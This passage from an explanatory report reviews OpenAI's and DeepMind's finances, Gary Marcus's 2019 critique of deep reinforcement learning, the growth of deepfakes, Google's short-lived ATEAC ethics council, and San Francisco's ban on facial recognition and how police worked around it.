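Zitron's headline gives a larger 2025 loss of $38.5 billion, which reflects a $41.55 billion non-cash charge for changes in the estimated value of investors' convertible stakes and warrants. The operating loss better reflects what the business costs to run. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, notes that the operating loss is shrinking relative to sales, though he mistakenly describes the ratio of loss to revenue as spending. For every dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent $3.37 and lost $2.37 in 2024, and spent $2.60 and lost $1.60 in 2025.

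About half of the 2025 spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, mostly for research and development. That was more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Kahn had suggested in 2019 that some of the first billion might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases, which now looks like a large underestimate.

New investors have covered the gap so far. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in funding, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round grew to $122 billion, and OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By November, investors had reportedly put in another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new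 funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

OpenAI's research now earns substantial revenue. Deutscher cites a report that revenue reached an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of September 2026, up 77% in a year. But she also cites commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centers, over thirteen times that rate, so OpenAI still depends on investors expecting much more growth.

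### DeepMind's 2018 accounts

DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018 and more than $1 billion over three years, according to *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about 37 times DeepMind's 2018 loss.

DeepMind's British accounts, which are in pounds, put the loss at about £470 million on revenue of about £103 million, which implies costs of roughly £570 million. Staff and related costs made up nearly £400 million of that. DeepMind also had debts of just over £1 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet.

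These numbers are a weaker measure of DeepMind's usefulness than they seem. Its revenue came mainly from other Alphabet companies, which used its research to run data centers more efficiently, for example. If Google had paid DeepMind £470 million more for the same work, DeepMind would have broken even and Alphabet's overall finances would have been the same, apart from taxes. DeepMind also owed its debt to Alphabet. A bank could have forced it to close, but Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of the debt in 2019.

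### Marcus's essay in Wired

Gary Marcus used the loss to question the direction of the whole field. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* summarizes his August 2019 essay, which first granted that the losses could be seen as investment in advanced research. Marcus then argued that the lack of a payoff suggested a dead end in deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The method had produced neither general intelligence nor practical successes such as self-driving cars. He also thought the spending took money away from better ideas, including approaches based on cognitive science, and warned that investors might abandon AI if bets as large as DeepMind did not pay off.

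Marcus had something to gain from this argument. He was promoting *Rebooting AI*, a book that urged the field to imitate human intelligence more closely, and in June he had announced a robotics company with Rodney Brooks. DeepLearning.AI also had a stake, since it teaches the methods he was criticizing. It replied in its article that a technology company has to invest in young technologies or risk losing its business to them, and that slow progress in one method was no reason to predict doom for every method.

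Many of the replies on Twitter were about money. One user agreed that deep reinforcement learning was brittle and struggled beyond toy problems, but said that DeepMind cost Google only about 1% of its profit and brought it talent and good publicity. The cost was closer to 2% of Alphabet's 2018 profit of about $31 billion, which is still a small share. Others listed achievements that Marcus had left out, such as DeepMind's work on protein folding and its speech-generation system, WaveNet.

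### How his claims fared

DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, for 2020, when its revenue tripled to about £826 million. This does not refute Marcus, because the money still came from Alphabet. A parent company's decision to pay more is weak evidence that the research was worth more, so a fair test has to look at what the research produced.

The clearest success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It may also prove lucrative. *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of this work, was seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion. That would be far more than DeepMind had lost by 2019, though a valuation reflects only what investors hope for. AlphaFold shows that Alphabet was right to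 keep funding DeepMind, but it is little evidence for learning by trial and error, the method Marcus criticized, because it learned mainly from known protein structures.

He was wrong to see that method as a dead end. By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a standard part of training language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They then have it attempt many math or programming problems and reward it for correct answers, which software can check. They also make models more helpful by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer.

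Marcus had a point about reinforcement learning as it was used in 2019. DeepMind's game systems often started from random play, which works when a program can play millions of games and sometimes win by luck. A program that writes random symbols will practically never prove a theorem, so it gets no reward to learn from. A language model starts much closer to a solution. If it solves a hard problem once in 20 tries, 64 attempts will produce about three successes, and training can build on those. Reinforcement learning became widely useful once developers combined it with another method that supplied general knowledge.

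One of DeepMind's own systems provides some evidence for both sides. In 2024 AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement, but it wrote its proofs in a formal language that a conventional program could check, in line with Marcus's long-standing call for hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules.

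Waymo, another Alphabet company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Since it also relies heavily on recorded driving and detailed maps, it is a poor test of reinforcement learning. General intelligence is harder to judge because people disagree about what would count. Still, current models write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Reinforcement learning helped make them good at these tasks, so Marcus was too pessimistic about where it could lead.

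DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023 to build the Gemini models, and is now central to Google's business. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, links the chief executive's departure in the summer of 2026 to low morale, the loss of many talented staff and delayed models. By late November, his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build better AI had brought Gemini closer to its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

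Marcus's warning about investors has held up worst of all so far. Investors have put much more money into AI since 2019 and tolerated losses far larger than DeepMind's. His complaint that this money crowds out other approaches is harder to test, because nobody knows what cognitive scientists would have built with even a small part of the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

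## Deepfakes, Google's ethics council and city bans on facial recognition

While investors argued over what AI research was worth, others tried to restrict how companies and governments used AI. In 2019 lawmakers took up deepfakes, Google employees protested the company's choice of ethics advisers, and San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. Disputes like these probably explain much of that year's rise in coverage of AI governance.

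### Deepfakes

The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit user u/deepfakes, who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but other programmers kept improving the user's public code.

A typical face swap of this kind starts with many pictures of two people, A and B. A neural network called the encoder, E, compresses each picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a second network, called a decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from that list. A and B share the encoder but have separate decoders, D_A and D_B. Training adjusts the networks until D_A(E(a)) looks like a for every picture a of A, and D_B(E(b)) looks like b for every picture b of B. Because the same encoder is used for both people, its numbers mostly describe things any face can have, such as an expression or a tilt of the head,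 and each decoder fills in one person's features. To make the fake, the program computes D_B(E(a)) for each video frame a of A, which gives B's face with A's expression, and blends that face into the frame.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* said that anyone could make deepfakes with a program called FakeApp. That was a slight overstatement in 2019, when many such programs still required a powerful graphics processor and some programming knowledge. But people without either could pay someone else to make a deepfake. One online service needed 250 photos of the target and two days of processing, and prices started at $2.99 a video.

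*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) is the source of those details and of the year's best-known count of deepfakes. The researchers worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection and so had a reason to stress the threat. They found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018. About 96% were pornographic, and every pornographic video the researchers analyzed showed a woman. The four largest deepfake pornography sites with public viewing figures had a combined total of over 134 million views.

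To get these numbers, they searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and counted the videos on nine sites devoted to deepfakes. The same search on YouTube mostly turned up videos about deepfakes, so there they counted only channels that specialized in making them. This would have missed a political fake posted from an ordinary account, so the true share of pornography was probably somewhat below 96%, but it's unlikely to have been far below. They found only 622 non-pornographic deepfakes, and would have had to miss more than 13,000 others for pornography to make up less than half.

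Their description of the victims is less reliable. They reported that 99% of the women worked in entertainment, but they looked up professions by name in Wikidata, a public database of mostly well-known people. A woman whose former boyfriend had made a deepfake of her would rarely appear there, and he might never have posted it on a public site.

Much of the public debate was about elections instead. Fears about elections had also affected reports on GPT-2, which some journalists called "deepfakes for text". According to Tech Times (2019), Henry Ajder, who led the research at Deeptrace, complained that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while deepfake pornography was already harming many women.

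Deeptrace's founder added to the political worry by presenting cases from Gabon and Malaysia in the foreword as perhaps the strongest signs that deepfakes were destabilizing politics. In Gabon, the government released a video of President Ali Bongo after months out of sight, and opponents called it a deepfake because he looked odd. Soldiers cited the video when they attempted a coup a week later. In Malaysia, a minister dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. The harm in Gabon seems to have come from people's knowledge that deepfakes exist, which gave them a reason to distrust a recording that was probably real. This is a problem for Hugh Zhang's argument about GPT-2 that publicity is the best defense against deceptive technology.

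The most famous political fake of 2019 was made with basic editing software, without the neural networks used for deepfakes. In May someone slowed down a real recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. Ajder and colleagues call this a "shallowfake", a term from Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness. One Facebook page's copy received over 2.2 million views in 48 hours, and the edit evidently convinced the people who called Pelosi drunk in the comments. A detector that looked for traces of a generated face would have found none.

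In October 2019, California passed one law that let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and another that restricted deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Since then, American lawmakers have done more about sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Election deepfakes are harder to ban because political speech has strong constitutional protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a newer California law against them on those grounds.

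Political deepfakes did arrive. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, which he still won easily. The growth in fraud is clearer. In 2019 an insurer said that criminals had imitated an executive's voice to take $243,000 from a British energy firm, though it released no recording. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The abuse of women that Deeptrace counted has become easiest of all, and no longer takes 250 photos or two days of processing. In January 2026 regulators in several countries acted against Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after users had it undress women in ordinary photographs.

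### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that it would consider difficult questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council, which had no power over Google's decisions, would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

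The council had eight members: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a language-technology researcher; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone and automation company Trumbull; Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath; Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation; Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher; and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

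Critics objected to Gibbens because Trumbull worked for the defense industry. Thousands of Google employees had protested the year before against supplying the US military with AI to analyze drone footage, and her appointment reopened that argument.

James drew much more anger. The Heritage Foundation opposed legal protections for LGBTQ people and favored strict limits on immigration, and her critics accused her of sharing and promoting those views. Because AI systems sometimes misidentify transgender people, an employee who helped draft the protest letter thought it shocking to give a say over those systems to someone who "denies trans people exist", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Google defended the appointment as "diversity of thought". The letter, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+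 googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019), called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity".

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 employees had signed the letter, and the number soon reached nearly 2,500, along with more than 300 people outside the company, according to Common Dreams (2019). On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it, saying only that it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

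In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James rejected the charge of bigotry and compared the hostility to what she had met at 12, when white pupils attacked her for integrating their school. She also wrote that conservatives suspected Google of skewing its search results, and that the invitation had reassured her. She asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against regulation. This fits MIT Technology Review's suggestion that Google had chosen her partly to appease its critics on the right. Google's chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time.

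Two other members agreed with much of the criticism of James but wanted to keep the council. Floridi called her appointment "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her, but he thought it wrong to resign before trying to do some good. Bryson said she would have tried to persuade James in the meetings. According to Business Insider, Bryson also complained that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves".

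*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) describes plans to spend an entire day of the council's first meeting testing a proposed Google policy on facial recognition. Google had wanted outspoken people who knew things its own staff did not, and Bryson thought it had found them. She concluded that everyone would be less safe without the council, including the minorities on whose behalf people had attacked it. Her conclusion is hard to judge because Google could have ignored the council's recommendations. Still, a full day of informed criticism would have been useful, and Google could have held that session without James.

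Many outside experts thought the council was badly designed, regardless of who sat on it. Several explained why in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Sam Gregory, who had coined "shallowfake", wanted a group with the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that engineers changed constantly, and criticized Google for not explaining how it had picked the members. Google hadn't told the members beforehand who else would serve, which may be why it failed to foresee the dispute. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, noted that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a legal council with a single lawyer. Others used the term "ethics-washing", which the researcher Ben Wagner defines as a superficial effort to look ethical, mostly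 to the public or lawmakers.

Removing James would have satisfied the petition but done nothing about these complaints. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. ATEAC could have objected to that but could not have prevented it. The employees had more influence than the council in 2019 because Google needed their work, though they used that influence to stop an appointment rather than to get binding rules.

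### City bans on facial recognition

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–1 to ban the city's own use of facial recognition, the first such ban by an American city. The board passed an amended version on 4 June, and it became law without the mayor's signature.

That version, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it. A department that received a facial recognition result it had not requested had to record this in a yearly report. The ordinance also required the board's approval for other surveillance tools, including license-plate readers and gunshot detectors.

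The ban applied to the police and nearly every other part of the city government. The District Attorney and the Sheriff could still use a particular technology in investigations and prosecutions if they certified in writing that they needed it. Federally regulated areas of the airport and port were also exempt. The ban did not cover businesses or private individuals, so a shop could still scan customers' faces. Nor did it cover federal agencies, which the city had no power to regulate.

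Supporters of the bans had two main arguments. The first, which would weaken as the software improved, was that it made mistakes, especially with people of color, so police might arrest the wrong person. To search for a suspect, the software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar lists. Even rare errors add up in a large database. Fortune (2019) reported that an FBI system held about 411 million photos. If a program wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, one search of that many photos would produce about 411 false matches. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although the best programs did far better. A month later, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man,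 for a theft he had not committed.

The second argument was about privacy. The supervisors wrote in the ordinance that facial recognition would threaten people's "ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". This argument gets stronger as the software improves, because a system that never misidentified anyone could record every protest, clinic or church a person visited. About half of Americans were already in a face database that police could search, according to a 2016 Georgetown study cited by Fortune.

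Police replied that the technology helped them find criminals and missing people, as MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* reports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank backed by technology companies, argued for oversight instead of a ban. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, rejected comparisons with surveillance in China, arguing that Americans have strong constitutional protections. He joked in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that San Francisco risked becoming Cuba, "frozen in time with outdated technology". Oversight could deal with many errors, for example by forbidding arrests based only on a match. It addresses the worry about monitoring less well because it relies on police to report what they are doing.

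When San Francisco's supervisors voted for the ban in May 2019, the Review-Journal reported that the city's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. But Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reports that the police confirmed to Wired in December that they had begun a 90-day trial of software for searching mugshots in January 2019. They turned off access when the trial ended, but did not dismantle the servers until the ban took effect.

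Wired also reported that the city had accidentally outlawed many of its own iPhones, as TechSpot's *San Francisco tweaks facial recognition ban* notes. The ordinance covered software that verifies a person's identity as well as software that searches for a person, and iPhones unlock by verifying their owner's face. Turning the feature off did not help, because departments could not possess the technology at all. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), passed unanimously in December, fixed this. A department may now own a device with built-in facial recognition if it needs the device for other work, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. City workers must unlock their phones with a passcode.

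Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed similar bans in the summer of 2019, and Berkeley did so in October. Northampton, Boston and Easthampton in Massachusetts had also passed bans by the end of 2020. Portland, Oregon, passed one that year that also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

Some police departments got around the bans by relying on other agencies. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that Easthampton's police could use matches from other police forces but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief believed her department could accept both, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said Northampton's law had no such exception.

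San Francisco's police asked outsiders to run at least five facial recognition searches after 2019, according to a 2024 Washington Post investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. A regional intelligence center ran some and the police in neighboring Daly City ran others, but none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, made at least 13 requests, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*. These are small numbers for several years of police work, so the bans probably prevented most searches. But the counts include only requests that reporters found in police documents, and San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said police were using the technology without admitting it.

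The original San Francisco ordinance plainly forbade such requests. The December amendment made this less clear, because it limited the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The police could argue that Daly City's computers are not city-issued. But the amended ordinance still excuses the department for receiving a match only if it did not ask for one, a condition that would make little sense if asking were legal.

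Other governments reversed their bans openly as concern about crime grew. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature approved, then allowed it again in 2022. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but let its police use it to investigate serious crimes from 2022.

San Francisco has kept its ban on facial recognition but loosened other rules on police surveillance. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy on it, and keep using it after that unless the city's supervisors reject the policy. The measure also made it easier for the police to use drones and public cameras. The ban was still in the San Francisco Administrative Code in November 2025, and it overrides the looser rules. But if the city ever lifted the ban, the police could search footage from the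 new cameras and drones for faces.

*Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the supervisors were due to consider reducing oversight further in July 2026. In November, *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) said the city had reversed direction since 2019.
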